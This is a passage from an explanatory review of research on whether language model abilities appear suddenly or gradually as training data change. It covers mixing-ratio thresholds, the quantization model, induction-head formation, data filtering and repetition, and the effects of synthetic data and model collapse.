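The simpler one, subsampling, discards most of the facts. Suppose a source describes a million people and its mixing ratio is half the critical ratio. If the developer keeps 250,000 of those people and repeats their biographies to fill the same number of tokens, each remaining person appears four times as often. The critical ratio falls to about a quarter of what it was, so the source's mixing ratio is now about twice the critical ratio. The model then has a chance of learning the 250,000 biographies, when it would have learned almost none of the original million.

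The second method is to rewrite the facts compactly. A 100-token biography may contain only a handful of details, with the rest being grammar and padding. If a 25-token version gives the same details, the same token budget fits four times as many repetitions. Unlike subsampling, this keeps every fact. If a model does the rewriting, the result is also synthetic data. The number of tokens, the mixing ratio and the compute can all stay the same while the model goes from below the threshold to above it, so someone looking only at those three figures couldn't tell what caused the new ability.

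*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) independently supports subsampling, finding that pruning the training data can improve a model's memory for facts. Talwar explains in a conference abstract on this work that once the facts contain more information than the model can hold, accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow. Uneven frequencies make the shortfall worse. The proposed remedy uses the training loss to select fewer facts and even out their frequencies. This supports the idea that facts compete for space, but it concerns how efficiently a model uses its capacity and doesn't show a sharp threshold in the mixing ratio.

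If a corpus contains both a text and a compact rewrite of it, the model may store the same fact twice. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which 35-million-parameter models learned the same facts about invented people as biographies and as question-and-answer pairs. With 15,000 people, the models answered almost all the questions correctly but did worse on the biographies, which suggests that the two formats were competing for capacity. Biography accuracy was higher when each format had its own set of tokens. A compact version could therefore help a model answer one type of question but leave less capacity for the longer text.

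Repeating a fact too often can also make a model retain it less well. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) removed every paragraph containing the facts to be tested, then put controlled numbers of copies back into the corpus. Beyond a certain number of copies, the models retained less of the knowledge, an effect the paper calls memory collapse. Enlarging the corpus from 58 billion tokens to 75 and 100 billion made the collapse occur at higher frequencies but did not eliminate it. The capacity theory doesn't predict this collapse, because in its equation a higher frequency always makes a fact more worth storing. The useful range of repetition may therefore have an upper limit as well as a lower one.

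### Would frontier models show the same effect?

The power law suggests that they would, and at very small mixing ratios. But Gu and colleagues' largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, and their runs at 2.8 and 6.9 billion were short. The largest model in Smith and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, about 230 times as many. Even if the power law holds up to that size, the measured and predicted exponents give critical ratios that differ by a factor of two.

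A bigger problem for the extrapolation is that real sources overlap with the rest of the corpus. The invented people appear nowhere else, so their frequency depends entirely on one mixing ratio, whereas the facts in an encyclopedia also appear in news articles, school notes and forum posts. Dai and Zheng point out in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) that a skill found in several sources keeps a fairly stable total frequency when the mixture changes, which makes it less likely to cross from unlearned to learned. The best candidates for a threshold would be sources that share little with the rest of the web, such as the manual for an obscure programming language.

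Real facts also differ greatly in frequency, and this changes the mathematics. In Dai and Zheng's model, basic skills are common to all sources, or domains, and each domain also has specialised skills whose frequencies follow a power law. The commonest specialised skills are worth storing even when the domain is a small part of the mixture. The rarer ones become worthwhile one after another as its share rises. For two domains with the same power law, the capacities they receive are in the ratio

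(h₁/h₂)^(1/(b+1))

where h₁ and h₂ are their mixing ratios and b is the exponent with which each domain's loss falls as its capacity grows. If b is 0.283, doubling one domain's share relative to the other raises its relative capacity by a factor of about 1.7. Nothing in this formula jumps. It applies to models with plenty of room beyond the basic skills, so a domain with a very small share could still get no capacity for its specialised skills.

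Dai and Zheng compared their theory with the losses of 64 models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on a different mixture of 17 domains from the Pile. Capacity allocation alone predicted the losses on unseen mixtures with an average error of 2.1%, slightly better than the best existing formula, which needed many more adjustable numbers. This is good evidence that natural domains compete for capacity and that their average losses respond smoothly to changes in the mixture, but it doesn't show how any one skill responds. In the simpler version of the theory, a model has either learned a skill or not, so each skill has a threshold even though the domain's total loss has none.

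Factual recall in released models looks similar. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers automatically against databases of published work. Their main analysis covered 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They estimated each topic's frequency in the training data from the number of scholarly works about it. Reference quality followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithms of model size and topic frequency, and these two variables explained 60% of the variation.

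The curve is very gradual. Its slope is 1.48 for each tenfold increase in model size and 0.46 for each tenfold increase in topic frequency. At these slopes, for the quality to rise from 10% to 90%, a model would have to grow about 930-fold, or a topic would have to become several billion times more frequent, which is far more than the range of topic frequencies in the study. In the raw results from Meta's Llama models, the proportion of references that passed every check also rose gradually, from 30% at 8 billion parameters to 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion.

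Each paper could still have its own threshold, and the citation counts suggest how these thresholds could add up to a gradual curve. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models seem to recall progressively more obscure papers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, including that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size in the BLOOM family.

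None of this tests Gu and colleagues' exponent, because counts of scholarly works and citations are poor measures of how often a fact appeared in training. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training corpora and acknowledge that only controlled pretraining experiments could show that frequency causes recall. Still, their results make it unlikely that factual knowledge as a whole would appear suddenly at one model size. Knowledge from a narrow source could still appear that way if the source's contents are about equally common in the training data.

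The theory also assumes that a model has trained long enough to reach its best allocation. The invented biographies appeared hundreds or thousands of times, but a frontier model may see a rare fact only a few times. The number of exposures may then limit learning more than capacity does. Dai and Zheng allow for this with a second term that shrinks as the model sees more tokens from a domain. Adding it reduced their average error from 2.1% to 1.5%, so both limits probably matter in ordinary training.

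Some thresholds in the mixing ratio may have little to do with the model's storage capacity. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, argues that an ability appears when several components of a network happen to line up at once, and that having all but one in place gives almost no benefit. Dong, an independent researcher, continued training small Pythia models on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens, which give practice in copying. The copying ability formed in all ten runs above a certain concentration of these passages and in none of the twelve runs below it.

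In these experiments, the ability also never formed if the passages arrived too late in training. Resetting the weights that control where the network's attention goes restored the ability to learn in all six runs, but resetting the weights that control what information it passes on restored it in none. The number of parameters stayed the same, so model size was not the obstacle. This is preliminary work on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and copying is a different task from memorising biographies. But if Dong is right, a larger model won't automatically learn from a small source that was below the threshold for a smaller model, because the timing of the data also matters.

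Some effects of data composition carry over to larger models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how models learn to compare two entities. In controlled experiments, the composition of the data determined which phases appeared and when. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on natural text. But these phases occur over the course of training, so they don't show that a large model has a critical mixing ratio.

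## Why does average performance stay smooth as data grow?

A model could learn thousands of skills abruptly and still have a smooth loss curve, provided it learned them at different times. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a mathematical model that predicts how fast average performance should improve. Smooth average improvement therefore gives little assurance that any particular skill will develop gradually.

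### The quantization model

The model assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta. A piece might be a fact, a rule or a procedure, and a network either has it or lacks it. Networks learn the most often needed pieces first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If we number the skills from the most common to the rarest, the chance that predicting a given token requires skill k is:

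p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) makes the probabilities add up to one. In the basic version, each token depends on only one skill.

Suppose a network learns a skill once its training data contain τ examples of it. A dataset of D tokens has about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the rarest skill the network learns is the one for which D × p_k = τ. Solving for that skill's number, n, gives:

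n = (D / (τ × ζ(α+1)))^(1/(α+1))

The number of learned skills therefore grows as D^(1/(α+1)).

Let b be the loss on a token whose skill the network lacks, and a the loss once it has learned the skill. The average loss is a plus (b − a) times the share of tokens that need an unlearned skill. Adding up p_k for every skill beyond n gives, approximately:

L = a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

Substituting for n shows that the part of the loss above *a* falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). This is a smooth power law, like the data term in Hoffmann's formula, even though the network learns each skill in a single step.

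The derivation applies to a network that rereads a fixed dataset. For a network that reads each text once, Michaud and colleagues assume that the training time a skill needs is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. This assumption leads to the same exponents.

### How little one skill moves the average

If α is 0.4, the remaining loss falls as D^−0.286, close to the D^−0.28 in Hoffmann's formula. The table also assumes that a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn.

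| Training tokens | Skills learned | Share of tokens that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 billion | 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 2.47 billion | 16,400 | 1.7% |
| 12.4 billion | 51,800 | 1.0% |
| 124 billion | 268,000 | 0.5% |

Average performance stays smooth because each new skill lowers the loss only slightly and the skills are learned in close succession. Doubling the data from 1.24 billion tokens adds 6,400 skills but lowers the remaining loss by only 18%. Once the network has 10,000 skills, 0.014% more data is enough for the next one. That skill matters for about one token in 1.2 million, and learning it removes 0.004% of the remaining loss. If the loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 1, the average would fall by about 0.000003, too little to distinguish from noise.

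The individual thresholds in this example are very sharp. If the corpus is a random sample of text, the number of examples of a skill will differ from its expected value by about 3%, so the chance that the network has learned the skill rises from 10% to 90% as the data grow by about 8%, a transition width of 1.08. If one example were enough to learn a skill, the width would be 22, because a rare item might appear early or late. Under this model, skills that take many examples to learn have the sharpest thresholds.

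### Do networks learn in steps?

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on a small network with 500 artificial subtasks. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker for one of the subtasks. The network had to work out whether the number of ones at three positions was odd or even, and each subtask used a different set of positions. Learning only two of a subtask's three positions does not help. Subtask frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4.

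In experiments by Michaud and colleagues, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different dataset sizes, so the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents matched the theory less well. Loss was expected to fall with training steps at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45, and rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory predicts.

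Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found a bigger discrepancy. When one such task was ten times rarer than another, the network took only about twice as long to learn it. They attribute this to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. With some common optimisers, the task with the strongest training signal largely determines each update until the network has learned it, and then the task with the next strongest signal does. The network can therefore learn skills in closer succession than their frequencies would suggest.

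Real text fits the theory only loosely. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens depends on several skills, each of which helps a little. They also acknowledge that discrete skills may not exist, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size.

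A different method gives stronger evidence of steps in language models. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split changes in the loss among groups of similar examples. They found breakthroughs in both synthetic arithmetic and English text that the average loss had hidden. But a sudden improvement on a group of examples doesn't prove that the model acquired one indivisible skill. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that several partial gains at the same time would look identical.

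### What a smooth average leaves open

We should expect average performance to stay smooth whether models learn individual skills gradually or abruptly, so the smoothness is evidence only against many skills jumping at the same time.

The average also weights each skill by how often the test text requires it, which may have little to do with the skill's importance. Recognising a certain type of security flaw might improve the prediction of one token in a million. A model that had just learned this skill would have almost the same loss as before, but someone using the model to look for that flaw would notice a big difference.

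Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a skill from how often it would help with prediction in the training corpus. In their theory, p_k and τ determine how much data the skill requires. But nobody can yet count the skills in a natural corpus, or the kind of tasks that Raventós and colleagues varied.

### When would the steps line up?

In the example above, about 250 skills of similar rarity would have to appear together to lower the remaining loss by 1% in one step. This could happen with uniform data, for example. Suppose a developer generates exercises of 10,000 equally common types, and a model needs 1,000 examples of a type to learn it. The model would learn none of the types from 800 examples of each, but all 10,000 from 1,200 examples of each. If the types had followed the power law instead, the same 50% increase in data would have raised the number of skills learned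 by only about a third.

Web text is never this even, but a program can easily produce data that is by filling in templates. A developer can add all of that data between one model and the next. Even then, the average loss would jump only if the test text included enough of these exercises. If the test text were ordinary web pages, a model could gain 10,000 new skills without a noticeable change in its average loss.

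The ability to do a task that needs several skills at once can also appear suddenly, without any jump in average performance. Suppose a task needs skills 3,000, 8,000 and 12,000 in the example above. The model can't do the task until it learns the rarest of the three, which takes seven times as much data as the most common. It can then do the whole task, although it has learned only one more skill.

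Real models seem to learn in roughly this order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked nine open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks over up to their first trillion training tokens. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chained simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models usually learned chained tasks after the simple operations they combine. They reached fixed accuracy levels on the tasks in similar orders (average rank correlation 0.81), even though they had trained on different data mixtures.

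Liu and colleagues could also predict a chained task's learning curve without testing it during training, from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. These predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This is encouraging for forecasters, though the tasks were very simple and the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart. The consistent order also did not hold when they defined emergence relative to each model's best score on a task.

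Many skills could improve suddenly at the same time if they depended on one shared component, because models would be unable to use any of them until that component formed.

### When induction heads form

The best-studied shared component is the induction head, an attention head that copies from earlier text. If a story has mentioned "Anna Petrova" and the word "Anna" appears again, the head attends to the word that followed it last time and makes "Petrova" more likely. These heads contribute to in-context learning and form abruptly during training.

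To find out when this happens, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of text sequences in each update, from 4 to 512, and the context length C, which is the number of tokens in a sequence, from 4 to 2,048. The number of tokens a model processed before the heads formed closely followed the formula:

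N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each update, this predicts that the heads form after about 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts about 820 million tokens, or about 390 updates. With bigger batches, the heads therefore form after more tokens but fewer updates. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and model size made no significant difference. Repeating six of the set-ups with different random seeds gave similar results.

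The formula doesn't include the total size of the corpus. Even 820 million tokens is about 0.3% of the 300 billion the Pythia models trained on. If the formula holds for larger models, extending a corpus from 10 to 20 trillion tokens can't cause induction heads to appear, because they will have already formed near the start of training.

The composition of the data does affect whether they form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text with the word-pair statistics of natural English, changing only how the text repeated itself. They varied the frequency of repetition, meaning how often a token that had already occurred came up again, and its reliability, meaning how often the same token followed it as before. Below a certain boundary, the heads didn't form. In the fitted curve, they reach half strength when:

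reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The curve rises from 10% to 90% of full strength when reliability increases 2.3-fold at a constant frequency, or when frequency increases almost ninefold at a constant reliability. The rise with reliability is a fairly sharp data-driven threshold, in text that at least resembles English. Further tests with fully synthetic data showed that other properties matter near the boundary. In one set-up near it, the heads formed only when the words had Zipf-like frequencies and fell into categories.

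A new component can also change what a model learns afterwards. Early in training, language models' predictions match human reading times increasingly well, but later the match stops improving or gets worse. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) found that this turning point came at about the time specialised attention heads formed, on most of the reading datasets tested. Switching off individual heads had mixed effects, but discouraging the heads from forming during training reduced the decline. If a larger or more varied corpus made a different shared component form late in training, it might affect many abilities at once. The experiments found no such component, but they looked for heads already known to form early.

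### Attention patterns that form at random times

Baherwani and colleagues traced sudden abilities in Pythia to attention patterns, and also studied why these patterns take so long to learn. They gave a one-layer transformer 16 random bits and had it predict 16 more. Each of the later bits depended on three of the earlier ones, and the model had to learn which three.

The loss stayed on long plateaus between sharp drops. The drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely came when two attention heads began attending to the right positions for one more output bit. The 16 rules were equally common and equally complex, yet runs with different random seeds learned them in different orders and at different times. Frequency therefore can't be the only thing that determines when a model learns a skill, contrary to the quantization model. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards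 the right positions, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately, so the difficulty lay in finding those positions.

Their other task used rows of coloured cells that change step by step. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, according to one of 256 rules, and the model had to infer which rule was in use. Longer rows made learning more abrupt, even though every update contained the same number of tokens. With 512 cells, the model had made no progress after 10,000 steps, but with its attention biased in the right direction, it started improving after about 100. In most set-ups, the number of different rules had little effect on the length of the plateau, whereas in the image experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, more tasks meant a longer plateau.

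If models struggle to find the right attention patterns, training them on synthetic data first might help. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on models with 160 million parameters. Before training on 10 billion tokens of web text, some models trained on 33 million tokens of a formal language of nested brackets, and others on 164 million tokens generated by cellular automata, which are systems like the coloured cells. They ran each condition with four random seeds and tested for new abilities every ten steps.

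With both types of synthetic data, models learned earlier to complete a word that had occurred before in the text, even after counting the extra training tokens. Neither type consistently helped models continue a numbered list. With one seed, the model trained on automata data learned to work out which of two people is receiving something, which the models in the other two conditions had not learned after 5,000 steps. No model learned to copy a longer sequence in that time. The synthetic tokens amounted to only 0.3% or 1.6% of the web text, so the results suggest that a small amount of unusual data can change when an ability appears. However, four seeds are too few for firm conclusions when the timing varies this much.

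### The best case for each side

Those who expect smooth progress can point out that most useful abilities combine many skills. Summarising a court ruling takes vocabulary, grammar, legal concepts and a sense of what matters, and a model weak in one of these can still write a passable summary. The Pythia results support this view, since the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model succeeded on different prompts for the same task at different points in training, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the result on any single prompt. The best-known shared component also forms early and on a predictable schedule.

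Models may also learn much of what they know gradually rather than in steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* describes a theory in which datasets take one of two forms. Some consist of separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and models learn these step by step, as in the quantization model. Others form one continuous surface that a network approximates more and more closely, so the loss follows a power law without any discrete skills.

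People who expect surprises can accept that average performance stays smooth. They are concerned about narrow abilities that need every part to work, where partial learning counts for little. If a developer trains only one full-size copy of a model, random timing also matters, because an ability that would rise gradually when averaged across many runs may be simply present or absent in that one. Developers can also make sudden changes to the data, such as adding large, uniform blocks of synthetic text, and these are the changes most likely to make steps in learning coincide. The stable order that Liu and colleagues found only partly answers these concerns, because it covers simple tasks of very different difficulty, and the order of tasks that are about equally hard could still be quite random.

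The case for smooth improvement is much stronger for overall loss and broad test scores than for a specific ability. Overall loss and broad scores would jump only if many skills happened to improve suddenly at the same time, which would be an unusual coincidence. Whether a specific ability improves smoothly depends on how many separate skills it needs, whether the model can manage without some of them, and how evenly the training data cover those skills.

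## How are frontier datasets changing?

A growing corpus can push a model past a threshold in one step only if the amount of some kind of data in it increases by a large factor at once. If the transition width is 3 and a developer adds 10% more of the relevant data with each new model, crossing the transition will take about twelve models, and users will see gradual progress. Whether a capability appears suddenly therefore depends heavily on whether developers add data steadily or in large blocks.

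### Total size and disclosure

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish the number of training tokens. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public table of such models last updated in February 2026, has Meta's Llama 4 Scout at the top with about 40 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. Totals have usually grown by a factor of about two or less from one model to the next:

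| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 (2024), 18 trillion | Qwen 3 (2025), 36 trillion | 2.0 times |
| DeepSeek | V3 (2024), 14.8 trillion | V4-Pro (2026), 33 trillion | 2.2 times |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (2025), 15.5 trillion | Kimi K2.5 (2026), 30.5 trillion | 2.0 times |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4.5 (2025), 23 trillion | GLM-5 (2026), 28.5 trillion | 1.2 times |
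| Google | Gemma 2 27B (2024), 13 trillion | Gemma 3 27B (2025), 14 trillion | 1.1 times |

If every kind of data grew in proportion, none of these increases would cross a transition of width 3 in one step. But the kinds of data can change too. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, then continued from that base model with about 15 trillion more, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported were a mixture of text and multimodal files. This was a block change regardless of how much the total grew.

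A dataset's total size is also a poor guide to a model's ability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Its developers published the entire training mix, which few others do. The corpus of *K2-Horizon* (2026), another open project, holds 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text and 16.3 terabytes of mathematics, code, reasoning and similar material. Ordinary web text is no longer most of what this project collected, though the proportions used in training may differ from the sizes on disk.

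Other developers publish much less. The tracker has no token count for several open-weight models from Mistral, xAI and Cohere. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omits the model's size and how its dataset was built. When a closed model gains a new ability, outsiders usually can't check which data changed.

### The remaining human text

Training datasets can't keep doubling for long on human writing alone. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text good enough for training and allows for training on it more than once. Doubling DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens three times would give 264 trillion, which is close to the 300 trillion estimate.

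They expected developers to use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032. The date depends heavily on overtraining, which means using more tokens per parameter than is optimal for training compute to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. They expected the text to run out by 2027 with fivefold overtraining and by 2025 with 100-fold overtraining. The published corpora are still far smaller than the 2025 date implied.

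Looser filters could make more text available for training. One research collection contains 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but a widely used filter keeps only 3.8 trillion of them. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether models need such filters. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the collection, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on each, repeating the data as needed.

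The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered ones. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered ones, given enough training. Even pages with their words in random order eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. This fits the capacity theory, since a larger model has room for material that a small one doesn't.

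Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on the whole collection would beat training on text selected by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite, so developers have reason to loosen their filters as models grow, but not to abandon them. If developers loosen filters in small steps, the extra text will enter training datasets gradually.

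### Repeating the best data

Developers can also train models on good text several times. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained on 570 billion tokens of selected web text for four passes, or epochs. The best number of passes is unclear. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four, while *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models were still improving after seven passes over a small, carefully filtered set. These models also did better than models trained for one pass on a larger, less filtered set.

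Other experiments favour variety. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), relaxing the quality filter usually worked better than repeating the highest-quality data, though the difference shrank once the pool was large enough to avoid heavy repetition. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that training on only the top quality tier began to hurt performance at about 10²¹ operations, apparently because the model had exhausted that data. These results are compatible if repetition helps while compute is scarce and stops helping once a model has learned most of what the small set contains.

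*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared one to seven passes over the data and found that the best number depended most on the domain, then on model size. For mathematics, larger models benefited from more passes. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) held the share of repeated tokens fixed and found that an intermediate number of repeats did the most damage.

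Repeating data adds no new tasks, but it can abruptly change the data's share of the training mix. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on five passes over 191 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics. Together, those passes made up 4.1% of all training tokens, whereas a single pass would have made up less than 1%. If a model learned this material only when its share exceeded 2%, repeating it would raise the share past that threshold without any new documents.

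### How much have better data helped?

Patel and Han (2026), in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, compared how much pretraining has gained from better data and from better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one public model recipe (a network design and its training settings). The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, uses a trained classifier to select pages from scrapes of the whole web. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2.

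They trained a model with each of the 49 combinations of the seven corpora and seven recipes, using about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per run, and also trained at other budgets up to 10¹⁹. They scored the models by their average on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and expressed each improvement as a compute multiplier. If a model needs 10¹⁹ operations to reach a certain score on an old corpus and 10¹⁸ on a new one, the new corpus has a multiplier of 10. At the largest budget, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 had a multiplier of 12.0, and the improvement in recipes had a multiplier of 3.7.

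The gains from better corpora and better recipes were largely independent. The sum of a fixed effect for the corpus and another for the recipe explained 88% of the variance in the 49 runs' scores, so a good corpus generally helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. This is evidence against the idea that corpora often support abilities that only a particular model design can learn.

It doesn't rule out a few such cases. The other 12% includes both interactions and noise, since each combination had only one run. If all of it came from a single combination, that combination's model could have scored 2.8 standard deviations higher than the two effects predict. A jump on one benchmark could also be much larger than it looks, because averaging over ten benchmarks shrinks it tenfold.

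The compute multipliers don't combine as consistently as the scores do. If the gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times were independent, they would multiply to about 44 times, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. The compute savings from better data and better recipes may partly overlap, or the multipliers may depend on the score at which the models are compared.

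The biggest gap in the evidence on data-driven thresholds is model scale. The additivity test used one compute budget, so it can't show whether a corpus affects large models differently from small ones. Even the largest runs used about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Model size did matter in the capacity experiments, where a source that was useless to a small model became useful to a larger one.

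Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less in large models. Small models have little capacity, so poor text displaces better text, while large models have room for both. Strict filtering also leaves too little text for a large run, so the developer has to repeat the same text dozens of times. Overtraining makes this shortage worse. Patel and Han also point out that compute multipliers understate the value of better training recipes, whose main contribution was to make very large training runs possible.

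The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText in Patel and Han's results, which seems anomalous. They suggest that little of the Pile's specialised material, such as patents and medical papers, helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A corpus could therefore give a model many new abilities while lowering its average score on a broad set of tests that don't require them.

Most of these corpora were different selections from Common Crawl, so the gains came largely from choosing better among existing pages. Gains from better selection can't continue indefinitely, and the experiment didn't test synthetic data, which is now one of the main ways to enlarge a corpus.

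### How developers make synthetic text

In the simplest method, a developer asks a model to rewrite a web page more clearly in the style of an encyclopedia, or as questions and answers. The result keeps most of the page's content.

Other methods start with less source material. To make pretraining data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had a model extract factual statements from Wikipedia articles and write a question about each. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset for which models expanded a set of mathematics and science problems over several rounds, producing harder questions with step-by-step solutions. These solutions, called reasoning traces, include steps that human authors often omit. For code, a developer can have a model write a problem, a solution and some tests, then run the tests and keep only the solutions that pass.

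Some corpora now contain a lot of synthetic text. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 in 2024 without any text from other language models, according to the tracker. The training data for Microsoft's Phi-4, released later that year, was 40% synthetic data and another 15% rewritten web pages. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text, for a mix of 20 trillion. A developer can commission this much text between one model and the next, so the amount of synthetic data can jump far more easily than the amount of web text.

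### How much synthetic text helps

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered Common Crawl text with either rewritten pages or new "textbooks" that a model had written from web keywords, then measured the loss on ordinary English text.

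At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten pages had no such advantage. In a finer search over mixing ratios, the best share of encyclopedia-style rewrites was consistently about 30%. The best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones.

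Textbooks were less useful, and training on them alone gave a much higher loss than training on web text. A mix with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds did not. Small runs often did best with under 5% textbooks.

Training data written by an 8-billion-parameter model worked better than data written by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement, and its encyclopedia-style rewrites were worse.

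It is uncertain how much synthetic data would help at the frontier. Kang and colleagues' extrapolations were less favourable to synthetic data for larger models than for larger data budgets. Their baseline was also unfiltered, and rewriting would probably offer less improvement over the carefully selected web text that developers use.

Loss changed smoothly enough with the amount of data that a curve fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens to within 0.41% on average. This is more evidence that average performance is predictable, even when the training mixture includes synthetic data. But the test texts excluded code and mathematics, where synthetic data seem most likely to teach narrow abilities that require getting every step right.

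### Does training on model output cause collapse?

Models can get worse when they train on the output of earlier models, an effect called model collapse. Kang and colleagues trace the formal account to Shumailov and colleagues (2023), who studied the effect over repeated rounds of training. Rare material is the most likely to be lost. If a fact appears once in a million documents, and a model generates a million new documents with the same frequencies, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents could not recover the fact.

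Keeping the original human text in the mix prevents this particular loss, because every new model is trained on the rare fact again, but synthetic text may still do harm. Kang and colleagues describe work by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) in which as little as 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. Dohmatob and colleagues conjectured that larger models might reduce the problem without removing it.

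Kang and colleagues found no decline from training on rewritten pages, but training on generated textbooks led to higher loss, which resembled what the theory predicts. Rewritten pages stay close to a human source, while a textbook generated from a few keywords depends much more on what the model already knows. They tested only one round, so they can't rule out damage that builds up over several generations of models.

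Synthetic text that underrepresents a rare skill could also push that skill's share of the training data below a threshold for learning it. DeepSeek removes batches of automatically generated and templated pages from its web data, partly to avoid model collapse.

### New skills or more of the same?

Adding more web text of the same kinds mostly gives a network more examples of skills it has already learned, plus some examples of rarer skills. In the quantization model, networks learn those rarer skills one after another, so adding this text should rarely cause several to appear at once. Rewriting web pages also adds few new facts or methods, but it can make existing ones frequent enough to learn.

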